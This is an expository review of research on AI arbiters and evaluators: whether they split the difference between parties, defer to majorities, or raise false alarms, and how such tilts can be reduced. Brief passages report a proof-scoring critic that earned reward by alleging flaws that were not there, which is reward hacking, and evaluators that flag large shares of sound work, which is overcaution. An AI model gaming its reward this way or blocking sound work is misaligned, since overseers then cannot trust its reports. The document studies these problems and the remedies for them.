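Awards near the midpoint don't prove that arbitrators are splitting the difference. In *Splitting-the-Difference in Interest Arbitration*, Farber (1981) argues that the parties choose their positions around the award they expect. If a union and an employer both expect a pay rise of about 5%, the union might demand 7% and the employer offer 3%. An award of 5% is then exactly in the middle, even if the arbitrator ignored both numbers.

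To find out what arbitrators respond to, researchers need disputes in which the facts and the offers vary independently. Farber and Bazerman (1984), in *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior*, invented 25 such pay disputes and gave them to 64 practising arbitrators. Each dispute came with facts such as inflation, pay settlements in comparable workplaces and the company's finances. The researchers assumed that an arbitrator has some idea of an appropriate award, based on the facts alone, and modelled the actual award as

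award = γ × appropriate award + (1 − γ) × weighted average of the two offers

The weight on the facts, γ, was large and increased as the offers moved further apart. The arbitrators therefore gave the offers some weight, but less when the offers were far apart. Bazerman and Farber (1985) conclude in *Arbitrator decision making* that these results contradict the naive view that arbitrators split the difference.

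About a quarter of the awards exactly matched one side's offer, and another 196 fell outside the range between the offers. An arbitrator who always chose the midpoint would never do either. The experiment's design partly explains these cases. Because the researchers set the offers without regard to the facts, both offers were sometimes too low or too high, and many arbitrators then chose the nearer one. Real unions and employers would seldom make such offers.

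Some employers and unions use final-offer arbitration, a response to the complaint that arbitrators compromise. The arbitrator must choose one of the two offers and cannot award a midpoint, so a side that makes an extreme offer is likely to lose. Farber and Bazerman had the same arbitrators decide the same disputes under this rule too. The two sets of decisions implied almost the same appropriate awards, which suggests that the arbitrators judged the facts in much the same way under both rules.

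Farber accepted that an arbitrator sensitive to the parties' demands can discourage bargaining. He proposed a closed-offer mechanism, which would make the award independent of the positions the parties took in negotiations.

### A test for splitting the difference

A simpler version of the same model can test a language model that acts as an arbiter:

award = w × evidence value + (1 − w) × midpoint of the two positions

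The evidence value is the amount the evidence supports. An arbiter with w = 1 ignores the parties' positions, and one with w = 0 always chooses the midpoint between them.

Suppose a contractor's invoices show that a client owes $60,000. The client offers $40,000 and the contractor demands $100,000, so the midpoint is $70,000. An arbiter with w = 0.5 awards $65,000, which is $5,000 too much. If the contractor instead demands $200,000 on the same evidence, the midpoint rises to $120,000 and the award to $90,000, so the contractor gains $25,000 by asking for more.

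The table shows the awards for three possible demands, in thousands of dollars. In each case, the client offers 40 and the evidence supports 60. The last column assumes that a final-offer arbiter chooses whichever position is closer to the evidence.

| Demand | Midpoint | Award, w = 1 | Award, w = 0.5 | Award, w = 0 | Final-offer award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 57.5 | 60 | 58.75 | 57.5 | 75 |
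| 100 | 70 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 40 |
| 200 | 120 | 60 | 90 | 120 | 40 |

Final-offer arbitration rewards the contractor for being moderate, but it can't award the correct amount unless one side proposes it.

A single award isn't enough to measure w. An award of 65 could come from an arbiter that gave half the weight to the midpoint, or from one that ignored the parties and misread the invoices. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing only the demand. If w stays constant,

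w = 1 − 2 × (change in award ÷ change in demand)

In the example, the award rises by 25 when the demand rises by 100, so w is 0.5.

The experimenter should try several demands, because w may change with the demand. Farber and Bazerman's arbitrators gave the facts more weight when the offers were further apart. If an arbiter had a w of 0.5 at a demand of 100 and 0.9 at a demand of 200, its award would rise only from 65 to 66. From those two awards, the formula would give a w of 0.98, and the experimenter would miss the compromise at the lower demand.

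The parties' positions also shouldn't contain useful information. A contractor may know about costs that the invoices don't show, so it can be reasonable to give a real demand some weight. The experimenter could avoid this problem by using a question that the evidence settles completely, such as how many errors there are, and by choosing the parties' answers at random.

To test for a stereotype, the experimenter would also have to run the same cases with the titles "mediator" and "arbitrator" and with no title. Any number in a prompt might influence a model's answer, whatever role the model has. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) gave eight models information about earlier scores when they judged 20 fixed texts, and concludes that such scores compromise a judge's independence. If two parties' numbers influence an arbiter's answer equally, the result looks the same as splitting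 the difference. A lower w with the title "mediator" than with no title would show that the title has an effect beyond that of the numbers.

Nobody appears to have published this test on language models. The closest experiments either allowed only two verdicts or had no disputing parties.

### Chairs and judges given only a title

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces the largest of these experiments, RI-Bench, which tests how models in senior roles use material from others. Eight models played chairs at the ICLR conference, judges at the US Supreme Court and chairs of UK parliamentary committees, in 12,392 runs in total. The basic prompt gave only a title, such as "You are the presiding Judge," and a task. A longer version added a list of the role's duties.

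In the conference experiment, an area chair read a paper, four reviews and the authors' reply, then recommended a decision. A program chair, who makes the final decision at a conference, read the same material plus the recommendation. Xie and colleagues used 118 real papers but had another model write the reviews. In the hardest condition, three generic reviews argued against the conference's actual decision and one detailed review argued for it.

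With the basic prompt, the program chairs followed the generic majority in 48% of cases. Deference explains only part of this, because models that read the paper without any reviews disagreed with the actual decision 31% of the time, so the reviews added about 17 percentage points. The effect varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5 disagreed with the actual decision 20% of the time with or without the reviews, while GLM-5.3's rate rose from 25% without them to 71% with them.

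The chairs weren't just averaging the scores. When Xie and colleagues removed every score from the reviews, the chairs followed the majority only 3 points less often. They also paid attention to detail. With two detailed reviews against two generic ones, they took the detailed side more often than they would have from the paper alone, whichever side it was:

| Position of the two detailed reviews | Chairs agreed with it after reading the reviews | Chairs reached it from the paper alone |
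|---|---|---|
| For the actual decision | 86% | 69% |
| Against the actual decision | 51% | 31% |

Enough generic reviews could outweigh a detailed one. In a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, chairs followed the generic side in 28% of cases when it had two reviews against one, 53% when it had three and 62% when it had four.

It is less clear that the chairs that sided with the majority were wrong to do so. The conference's decision is only a reference point, since conferences can reject good papers. Two machine-learning researchers checked the reviews of four papers. Both found that the detailed reviewer's individual points were accurate more often than a generic reviewer's. But one judged the three-review majority better grounded overall on all four papers, and the other did so on three.

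With the basic prompt, the program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 decisions, so it provided little protection against the area chair's mistakes. Developers who add a second arbiter as a safeguard may likewise find that it rarely changes the first one's verdict.

Xie and colleagues also used 119 papers on which the real reviewers had split three to one. They kept those votes and changed only which side had the detailed reviews. The chairs' decision stayed the same in 691 of 711 comparisons. The majority usually agreed with the conference's decision on these papers, so the chairs may have been either following the votes or judging the paper itself.

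The models did much better as judges. Each was given the record of a real Supreme Court case and excerpts from both sides' arguments, one of which contained a false statement about the case's history. Only 2.9% of the 3,832 rulings repeated the false statement as fact. The true rate may be lower, because human annotators checked a sample of 15 of these rulings and confirmed the error in only 5. The judges had the correct record, but they may also have drawn on what they learned about the cases in training.

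GPT-4o was also unaffected by an irrelevant influence in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), which repeated an experiment that had used 31 US federal judges. The model decided a simulated war crimes appeal in which the researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. GPT-4o applied the precedent regardless of sympathy, as students had done in the same experiment, while sympathy had influenced the judges. A model that had picked up a popular image of the merciful judge would have followed sympathy over precedent. But the experiment didn't vary what the parties asked for, so it can't show whether GPT-4o would split the difference over an amount of money.

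The committee chairs often cited claims without their limitations. They wrote reports on 120 real inquiries, using evidence from many witnesses. Xie and colleagues took one factual claim from each of two opposing witnesses and added two limitations to each, such as a small sample or a restriction to one region. When the chairs cited one of these claims, they left out both limitations 47% of the time, ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 65% for GLM-5.3-Flash. These percentages depend heavily on what counts as keeping a limitation. When three human annotators applied the same labels to a sample of reports, their rates ranged from 14% to 85%.

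A chair that habitually balanced the two sides would tend to cite both witnesses' claims or neither. Xie and colleagues' counts imply that 646 of the 960 reports written with the basic prompt cited at least one of the claims, and 415 of those cited only one. This is slight evidence against habitual balancing, although a report could have represented the other side with different evidence.

RI-Bench can't test whether arbiters choose a compromise, because its chairs had to accept or reject a paper and its judges had to rule for one party. It also can't isolate the effect of the senior role, because the models always had one, even when they read the paper without reviews. The same failures might occur with no assigned role.

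### What a list of duties changes

The longer prompts told the area chair to judge arguments by their evidence, "not by counting votes", and to engage with serious concerns raised by a minority. They told the program chair to override an area chair who only counted votes. These are instructions about how to decide, so any change they cause comes from the models following them, not from the title. The table gives averages over the eight models.

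| | Title and task only | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Chairs followed a generic majority against the actual decision | 48% | 28% |
| Chairs disagreed with the actual decision from the paper alone | 31% | 34% |
| Chairs followed a detailed majority that supported the actual decision | 99% | 91% |
| Judges repeated the false statement as fact | 3% | 3% |
| Judges identified and corrected the false statement | 9% | 25% |
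| Committee chairs left out both limitations of a cited claim | 47% | 33% |

The duties made chairs less likely to follow a weak majority, but also less likely to follow a well-argued one that agreed with the conference's decision. Whether this helps depends on how often majorities are wrong.

For a rough estimate, suppose that the conference's decision is always correct, and that the majority's reviews are detailed when it is right and generic when it is wrong. The duties then prevent 20 errors for every 100 papers on which the majority is wrong and cause 8 for every 100 on which it is right, so they reduce total errors only if the majority is wrong on more than about 29% of papers. Among the 119 papers with real three-to-one votes, the majority disagreed with the conference on about 22%. At that rate, the duties would raise the chairs' overall error rate from about 11% to 13%. Real reviews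 don't divide so neatly into detailed and generic ones, so the estimate mainly shows that a prompt that does well on deliberately misleading reviews could increase errors on ordinary ones.

The average also combines two different responses. GLM-5.3 followed the generic majority in 71% of cases with the basic prompt and 33% with the duties, but still followed the detailed majority every time. It seems to have become better at telling strong reviews from weak ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's agreement with the generic majority fell from 51% to 25%, but its agreement with the detailed majority also fell, from 99% to 84%. With the duties, Sol disagreed with the conference's decision 43% of the time when it saw only the paper, but 25% of the time when three generic reviews argued against that decision. A model that ignored the generic reviews would have had similar rates in both conditions. Sol may have found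 the lone detailed review persuasive, or it may have read the instruction not to count votes as a reason to oppose the majority.

Claude Opus 5 had little room to improve as a conference chair, since it already followed the generic majority no more often than its own reading of the paper would predict. The duties barely changed that rate and lowered its agreement with the detailed majority from 98% to 92%. As a judge, however, Opus corrected the false statement in 53% of its rulings without the duties and 84% with them. Most of the other models hardly ever corrected it under the basic prompt. They usually gave the correct fact without saying that one side was wrong, which is enough for a sound ruling but less useful to a reader who wants to know which side to trust.

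The committee chairs cited more of the claims when they had a list of duties, but the change in which claims they cited doesn't seem to explain all of their improvement. On the 723 claims that they cited under both prompts, they kept more limitations when they had the list, and the share without either limitation fell from 46% to 33%. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B didn't improve at all, and the average improvement disappeared under one annotator's reading of the labels.

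Small differences between models or prompts in RI-Bench may not be meaningful. Xie and colleagues average the three kinds of success into one score, which ranged from 0.55 for GLM-5.3 to 0.86 for Claude Opus 5 with the basic prompt. When they reran GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of hard cases with the same software, its score rose by 0.08 with the basic prompt and 0.12 with the duties.

### When a middle position is available

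Other experiments let models compromise between opposing positions, but involved no parties whose claims could be right or wrong. In *Silent Arbitration*, Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) assigned a model two opposing personas with equal authority in a single prompt. A model might have to be both a buyer and a seller, or both risk-seeking and risk-averse. Five small and mid-sized models answered 20 ordinary requests for each of eight such pairs.

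The models sided with one persona in 45% of their answers, compromised in 30%, gave each persona a separate answer in 23% and refused in 2%. A language model rated how far each answer leaned towards either persona, and by its ratings 35% of the compromises leaned towards one of them. Balanced compromises therefore made up about a fifth of all answers.

The models' compromises regularly favored some personas over others. When the models compromised between a buyer and a seller, 62% of their answers leaned towards the buyer and only 30% were in the middle. When they had to be both a quantitative expert and a plain explainer, 45% of the compromises leaned towards the plain explainer. A count of the digits and statistics in the answers supports this result without relying on the language model's ratings.

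The models rarely explained what they had done. When Lee and colleagues asked whether the two personas were compatible, 96% of the models' answers mentioned a conflict, but half of their answers to ordinary requests did not. An arbiter that behaved this way could favour one party in an answer that looks balanced, and the parties would have no explanation to challenge.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. Models gave separate answers more often when the prompt presented the personas as two simultaneous identities, and took one side more often when it merged the traits of both personas without naming either. This change in framing affected the mix of answers almost nine times as much as paraphrasing one of the prompts did. The figures of 45% and 30% therefore depend on the prompts that Lee and colleagues chose.

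This is only indirect evidence about arbiters. The models had to act as both personas, whereas an arbiter is not a party to the dispute. Their prompts didn't call them mediators or arbitrators, and most of the conflicts had no correct resolution, so a one-sided answer was no more accurate than a balanced one. The experiment does show that models don't always compromise when a prompt gives them conflicting personas.

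Models can struggle to balance opposing views even when their task is to find a compromise. Bhattacharyya, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View*, gave Claude 3 Opus pairs of opposing views about whether a public place was safe or welcoming. With a single prompt, the model often focused on one view. The researchers then tried three more elaborate prompts, which all made the model list each side's suggestions before looking for common ground.

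Each of the four methods produced four compromises for each pair of views. A separate program scored how closely each compromise matched either view, and the researchers kept the four most balanced of the sixteen. If all the methods had been equally good, each would have supplied a quarter of the compromises kept. The single prompt supplied less than 1%, while the method that gave the model feedback on its balance supplied 46% to 50%. That method had an unfair advantage, because its feedback came from the same program that scored the compromises. But the simplest of the elaborate prompts still supplied 22% to 25% without this feedback. Claude 3 Opus is an old model, and newer ones may need less help.

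*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) looked at the opposite situation, in which a judge should not choose a side. It asked four models to judge arguments about issues without a clear human consensus, and counted how often they declared a tie or gave both sides the same score. The models leaned strongly towards the position they preferred, so a tendency to treat both sides equally would have improved their results.

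There is therefore little evidence that language models decide by compromising, as mediators are popularly imagined to do. When a middle position was available, they often took a side, and many of their apparent compromises leaned one way. The strict and lenient judges who conferred didn't settle on a middle position either. AI reviewers' narrow range of scores isn't evidence of compromise, because a reviewer that scores a paper alone has no opposing positions to reconcile.

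The title itself could still have the stereotypical effect. A model that usually takes sides might be more inclined to compromise when a prompt calls it a mediator, and less inclined when the prompt calls it an arbitrator. We can't know whether w would move, or by how much, without an experiment that changes only the title.

### AI arbitration in real disputes

Some people can already have an AI system draft the decision in their dispute. In November 2025, the American Arbitration Association opened its AI arbitrator to two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). According to the National Law Review, claims in such cases are limited to $25,000. The association has since extended the service to commercial disputes, according to its *AI Arbitrator* page.

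According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *use of ai in arbitral institutions*, the parties submit their claims and evidence, the AI system summarises them, and the parties check the summaries. The system then analyses the case and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, revises and finalises. Quinn Emanuel, another law firm, adds that the arbitrator reviews the summaries and the parties' comments on them before confirming the structure of the award.

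The association reports that early tests resolved disputes 20% to 25% faster and cut costs by at least 35%. Those figures do not measure whether the awards followed the evidence. A system could save as much time and money by always drafting an award halfway between the two parties' positions.

The system's developers trained it on arbitrators' reasoning from more than 1,500 construction cases. If those arbitrators gave weight to the parties' demands, the system could have learned to do the same. So if it does compromise, it could be imitating what arbitrators actually do rather than a popular stereotype of them, which may be inaccurate.

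The human arbitrator may correct a draft that gives too much weight to an inflated demand, but only if they assess the evidence independently. In RI-Bench, language models acting as program chairs almost always agreed with the area chairs' recommendations, though human arbitrators may be more willing to disagree with a draft. The amount of human involvement can also affect whether an award stands. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports an apparently novel Canadian decision that set aside an award for overreliance on AI.

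It is hard to tell from completed cases whether the AI arbitrator splits the difference because, as in Farber's objection, parties who expect a certain award may set their demands around it. Researchers would need the AI's drafts as well as the final awards, and an independent estimate of what the evidence supported.

The association's Resolution Simulator would make a better test. Launched in March 2026 for construction disputes, it uses the AI arbitrator's reasoning to give a confidential, non-binding decision based on one party's submissions. A researcher could submit the same invoices several times with different demands and see whether the simulated award changes. A contractor could do the same before filing a claim and, if larger demands produced larger awards, ask for more.

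## Ways to reduce the tilt and what they cost

Developers can make an evaluator less severe by rewording its prompt, checking its objections against evidence, moving its cut-off, retraining it, or changing what happens after it raises a flag. The experiments on these methods didn't vary the evaluator's role title, so they show how to reduce severity whatever its cause. Several also measured how many more faults the evaluator missed as a result.

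### Changing the prompt

The simplest remedy is to ask only for a verdict. On HumanEval, replacing Jin and Chen's longest prompt with their plain question lowered the five models' average false-alarm rate from 55.2% to 34.2% and raised their average miss rate from 3.4% to 7.4%. In a batch of 1,000 programs, 100 of them buggy, the plain question would produce about 189 fewer false alarms and about four more missed bugs.

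A developer who wants a fix can ask for it in a second message, after the model answers No. Jin and Chen didn't test this, but the first message would be the same as their plain question, so the verdicts should be the same. The plain question is only a partial remedy, because the models still rejected an average of 52.9% of the correct programs in MBPP when asked it.

Neutral wording presents the work as possibly sound or possibly faulty, and gives the model an acceptable way to report that it found no faults. Jin and Chen also recommend that reviewers cite the exact requirement the code violates, give an input on which it fails, and separate possible risks from confirmed violations, but they didn't measure the effect of this advice. Longer instructions can also overcorrect. In one case, a list of duties made simulated area chairs resist well-argued majorities as well as weak ones.

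### Checking objections against evidence

Jin and Chen did test a filter that uses the reviewer's proposed fix as evidence. When a model rejects a program and supplies a fix, the filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the requirement. There are four possible outcomes:

- If both versions pass and behave alike, the fix was unnecessary and the filter accepts the program.
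- If the original passes and the fix fails, the fix made the program worse and the filter accepts the original.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the filter goes back to the benchmark's tests and asks the model to judge again, up to twice. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

The table gives averages over the five models, all using the prompt that demanded an explanation and a fix.

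| Benchmark | False alarms before | False alarms after | Misses before | Misses after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.8% | 16.3% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| MBPP | 69.0% | 28.9% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| QuixBugs | 51.0% | 24.0% | 14.5% | 16.5% |

The filter removed far more false alarms than the plain question did, and added few misses. The small changes in misses may be partly noise. Gemini's miss rate on HumanEval fell from 7.8% to 6.4%, but a filter that only reconsiders rejections can't lower the miss rate, so the before and after figures probably come from separate runs.

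The main limitation is that the filter needs good tests, and a developer who has good tests can run them without asking a model. The correct programs in these benchmarks pass the benchmarks' own tests, so the remaining false alarms probably came from extra tests that demanded too much or from rejections without a usable fix. Jin and Chen attribute the extra misses on QuixBugs to its shallow tests, which some buggy programs pass.

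Statistical models allow a different kind of test, because they can simulate data to compare with real data. In *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo wrote each criticism of a statistical model as a short program that calculates some property of the data, such as how much radon readings vary in basements compared with first floors. The system runs the program on the real data and on many simulated datasets. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets in which the result is at least as high as in the real data. If this share is very small, the model rarely produces a result that high, and the system keeps the criticism.

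A critic that makes many criticisms will get some past this test by luck. If it makes 24 criticisms of a flawless model and tests each at the 5% level, there is a 71% chance that at least one will pass, assuming the tests are independent. Li and colleagues therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 24 tests, each criticism has to pass at about the 0.2% level.

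In simulations where Li and colleagues knew whether the model was flawed, the false-alarm rate closely followed the level they had chosen, so a user can set the critic's severity directly. The system also found more real flaws than standard checks of the mean and variance at the same false-alarm rate, so it wasn't just more lenient. When the researchers left one relevant variable out of a model of radon levels, the system kept five of 20 criticisms. Four named the missing variable, and the fifth described a real symptom but not its cause.

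With stricter testing, a real but weak flaw may not reach the required level, especially when the critic makes many criticisms. The critic also never saw the data, and it missed that a model could predict negative values for a quantity that was never negative.

Zhang and colleagues built EquiReview-R, a system that revises an existing AI review by checking each objection against the paper. For each objection, it records the alleged failure, the strongest evidence for and against it, and what would settle the question. It keeps objections that the paper supports, narrows those that claim too much, and removes those that the paper refutes or already answers. Unresolved objections stay if they could have serious consequences. The system then looks twice for weaknesses the review missed, once without seeing the revised review and once with it.

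Zhang and colleagues compared EquiReview-R with E3, the system that wrote the original reviews, on 271 papers. They also gave E3 about as many model calls as EquiReview-R used, to check whether extra computation alone explained the results.

| | E3 | E3 with more calls | EquiReview-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls per paper | 8.0 | 23.7 | 23.5 |
| Objections per review | 17.6 | 21.9 | 12.9 |
| Papers with a major unsupported or overstated objection | 15.5% | 17.3% | 8.1% |
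| Papers with a major omission | 14.4% | 13.7% | 12.5% |

EquiReview-R roughly halved the share of papers with a major unsupported or overstated objection, without leaving out more of the major weaknesses. However, it needed about three times as many model calls as E3. When E3 received the extra calls, it mostly wrote more objections.

The searches for missing weaknesses seem necessary, since the share of papers with a major omission rose to about 17% when either one was left out. A developer who copied only the part that removes objections might therefore reduce over-criticism but miss more faults.

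Zhang and colleagues also tested matched papers with and without an inserted flaw. EquiReview-R found 95.8% of the flaws and raised a false concern in 3.3% of the clean papers, compared with 96.7% and 10.8% for E3 with more calls. These rates give EquiReview-R a d' of about 3.6 and a criterion of about 0.05, compared with about 3.1 and −0.30 for E3. The revised reviews were therefore less severe and perhaps better at distinguishing flawed papers from clean ones.

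The results depend on the judgments of three language models from the same family. Two decided which objections were valid and major, and the third settled the 30.3% of items on which they disagreed. If models in that family make the same mistakes about what counts as major, the judges could agree and still be wrong. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking the results with domain experts before anyone uses the system.

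### Moving the cut-off

A developer who has some work with known scores can also leave the judge unchanged and correct its scores. The simplest correction is to subtract the judge's average error from every score. In this example, both judges score one point too low on average, so the correction adds one point to each score.

| Essay | Human score | Judge A | A corrected | Judge B | B corrected |
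|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Judge A's corrected scores are perfect. Judge B's now have the right average, but the best essay still has the same score as the worst. No formula applied to B's scores could separate the two, because B gave both essays a 2.

Song and colleagues' results on Korean essays show the same difference with real judges. Correcting the strict judge's average would lower its typical error (RMSE) from 0.97 to about 0.62, about the same as the ordinary judge's after the same correction. The strict and lenient pair also ranked the essays less accurately after conferring, and the correction would leave its error at about 0.73. These estimates treat the average of six models as a single judge, but they suggest that a developer can correct for a strict prompt more easily than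 for a bad discussion.

A developer can estimate a judge's average error to within about 0.12 points from just 100 essays if the judge's remaining errors have a standard deviation of 0.63, roughly that of the ordinary judge. But correcting every score by that average assumes that the judge is equally harsh towards good and bad work, which the developer should check on the same essays.

A bare yes or no has no cut-off to move. The developer can ask for the probability of a fault instead, or ask several times and count the votes. Suppose Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave such probabilities under Jin and Chen's plain question, with the d' of 2.61 calculated earlier. In 1,000 programs, 100 of them buggy, the signal detection model predicts these results:

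| Cut-off | Bugs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| As observed | 98 | 236 |
| Best if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm | 91 | 93 |
| Best if both errors are equally bad | 68 | 14 |

With the last cut-off, Claude would make 46 errors instead of 238, but it would miss 30 more bugs.

### Training against false alarms

Training can penalize an evaluator for false alarms. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) trained two small code models to label programs CORRECT or BUGGY. A model received a reward of 0.3 for answering CORRECT, whether or not the program was correct. It received a larger or smaller reward for answering BUGGY with an input that made the program fail, and nothing if the input didn't work. No such input exists for a correct program, so a model that raised a false alarm lost the 0.3 it would have received for answering CORRECT.

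The researchers varied the payoff ratio, which is the average reward for trying to prove a buggy program wrong divided by the 0.3 reward for approving it. They based the average on how often the model's inputs worked before this training, which was just over 70%. The table gives their results, with d' and c calculated from the rates.

| Model and payoff ratio | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d' | c |
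|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, before | 66% | 20% | 1.25 | 0.21 |
| Ratio 0.95 | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Ratio 1.25 | 39% | 3% | 1.60 | 1.08 |
| Ratio 2 | 74% | 21% | 1.45 | 0.08 |
| Ratio 3 | 93% | 55% | 1.35 | −0.80 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, before | 65% | 26% | 1.03 | 0.13 |
| Ratio 0.95 | 3% | 0% | – | – |
| Ratio 1.25 | 49% | 6% | 1.53 | 0.79 |
| Ratio 2 | 66% | 22% | 1.18 | 0.18 |
| Ratio 3 | 87% | 48% | 1.18 | −0.54 |

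The payoff ratio mostly determined how severe the models became. Below a ratio of 1, approving a buggy program earned more reward than trying to expose it, and both models almost stopped reporting bugs. At a ratio of 3, they called about half of the correct programs buggy. Sensitivity rose somewhat in every run that didn't collapse, so the training may have improved the models' judgement too. But each row comes from a single run, and at a ratio of 1.25, hit rates were still rising when training ended.

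The mix of training examples also mattered. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained the Qwen model only on buggy programs, at a ratio of 1.25, it soon called every program buggy, even the correct ones. Training a critic only on flawed work gives it no incentive to learn to approve anything.

Other researchers penalise mistaken criticism more directly. *ReCrit* (2026), which trains models on scientific problems, compares a model's solutions before and after criticism. The model gains 1 point for correcting a wrong solution and loses 1 for spoiling a right one. It gains 0.6 for keeping a right solution and loses 0.1 for leaving a wrong one wrong. If revising were certain to fix a wrong solution and spoil a right one, the model would score higher on average by revising only when the first solution was more than about 59% likely to be wrong. The reward therefore discourages changes based on weak suspicion.

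*ProCrit* (2026), a paper on sarcasm detection, has a critic give each answer a score s. The critic's reward is s − 1 if the answer is correct and 1 − s if it is wrong, so the penalty for giving a correct answer a low score equals the reward for giving a wrong answer the same score. However, if scores run from 0 to 1, the critic does best by giving 0 when it thinks the answer is probably wrong and 1 when it thinks the answer is probably right. This would leave few intermediate scores for a developer who later wanted to move the cut-off.

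A critic can also give the right verdict for an invented reason. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to score mathematical proofs 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, its reward depended on how close its score was to an expert's, so it could earn the full reward on a flawed proof by alleging a flaw that wasn't there. The researchers then trained a second model to check whether the alleged flaws existed and justified the score, and multiplied the reward by that model's rating, so a correct score with wholly invented reasons would earn nothing.

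The average quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The second model supplied both the training signal and this measurement, so part of the rise may come from the verifier learning to write criticisms that score well with that model. Shao and colleagues don't report separate false-alarm and miss rates for the verifier.

Trębacz and colleagues trained OpenAI's code reviewer to make fewer incorrect or unimportant comments, and accepted that it would find somewhat fewer bugs. They advise against using the same model to review people's code and to train a code-writing model. The code-writing model may learn to write overly cautious code to get the reviewer's approval, which makes later review harder.

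### Rare failures and many flags

Even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm the people who read an evaluator's flags. Suppose one response in 1,000 has a failure, and an evaluator catches every failure but also flags 1% of sound responses. Among 10,000 responses, it raises 10 correct flags and about 100 false ones. With 21 such evaluators making independent mistakes, about 19% of sound responses would receive at least one flag.

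*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes 21 evaluators used by MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Each evaluator looks for one kind of failure, such as excessive praise or a mathematical error, and passes its flags to analysts. When the company had a second model re-examine 140,000 reported failures, that model confirmed only 6% of them.

The team chose a judge model for each evaluator separately. It also softened many of the rubrics, for example by telling the judge to fail a response only if the violation was unambiguous, or only if it affected most of the response. Under the old rubric for excessive praise, a response could fail for containing three phrases of praise, even if it also corrected the student's work. Finally, for most evaluators, the team ran the same judge up to five times and flagged a response only if it failed every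 run.

On 2,482 synthetic test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while correct flags rose from 24 to 43, or from 0.6% to 49% of all flags. A stricter rule for raising flags can't by itself find more failures, but the team had also changed some judge models and made parts of nine rubrics stricter. The earlier and later counts aren't fully comparable, because people checked all 88 later flags by hand, while fixed rules sorted many of the earlier ones.

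To check for misses, Rohlfs and colleagues used 570 synthetic cases with severe, obvious failures. After the changes, each of the 21 evaluators caught all of its cases, whereas the worst had caught only 73% before. The test didn't measure how many moderate failures they missed. The unanimous rule could miss many of these, because one lenient run is enough to pass a response. If each run independently catches a subtle failure 90% of the time, all five runs will catch it only 59% of the time.

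The unanimous rule also removes only the false alarms that vary from run to run. If a judge flags a sound response by chance in a fifth of runs, five independent runs will all flag it about 0.03% of the time. But if the word "critic" makes the model reject the same sound response every time, all five runs will reject it and the rule won't help.

The team used the 2,482 cases both to choose the changes and to report their results, so the improvement may be smaller on new cases. It also made the changes together, so each one's contribution is unknown. The same methods failed for five other evaluators that checked whether a response had followed a long list of instructions. Those evaluators still flagged between 2% and 21% of the test cases.

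*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared remedies more systematically, for judges that choose the better of two answers or declare a tie. It tested nine procedures, including the plain prompt, on two sets of comparisons. It measured agreement with people's preferences on 400 ordinary comparisons from the MT-Bench benchmark. It also used 200 harder ones from LLMBar, each pairing a clearly better answer with one that had superficial appeal.

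"Swap" in the table means the judge sees the answers in both orders, and the result counts as a tie if the judge's two choices disagree. "Combined" adds a scoring rubric and step-by-step reasoning to the swap.

| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, swap | LLMBar, reasoning only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 87.0% |
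| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 83.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.0% | 83.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 62.3% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 60.0% | 70.5% |

The combined procedure helped three judges on ordinary comparisons and made little difference to the other two. On the harder comparisons, swapping the answers lowered every judge's accuracy because some correct choices became ties. A developer who adds this rule to an arbiter biases it toward the middle, even if the model has no such bias.

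Soumik's strategies target biases towards an answer's position, length or formatting, and none of them changes the judge's role. The results show that a strategy can help one judge and harm another, so Soumik argues for choosing the strategy for each model and task. They don't show how the strategies affect false alarms, because the judges never had to decide whether a single piece of work was faulty.

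### When a severe critic is worth keeping

A deliberately severe critic is useful when a second step checks its claims. The second step can remove false alarms but can't recover faults the critic never mentioned, so the critic should miss as few as possible.

With Jin and Chen's longer prompt, Claude would flag about 99 buggy programs and 324 sound ones in the earlier batch of 1,000. If a second step then confirms 95% of the real bugs and 10% of the false alarms, the developer receives about 94 correct flags and 32 false ones, so about three quarters of the flags are right. The second step has to check all 423 original flags, and it wrongly rejects about five of the correct ones.

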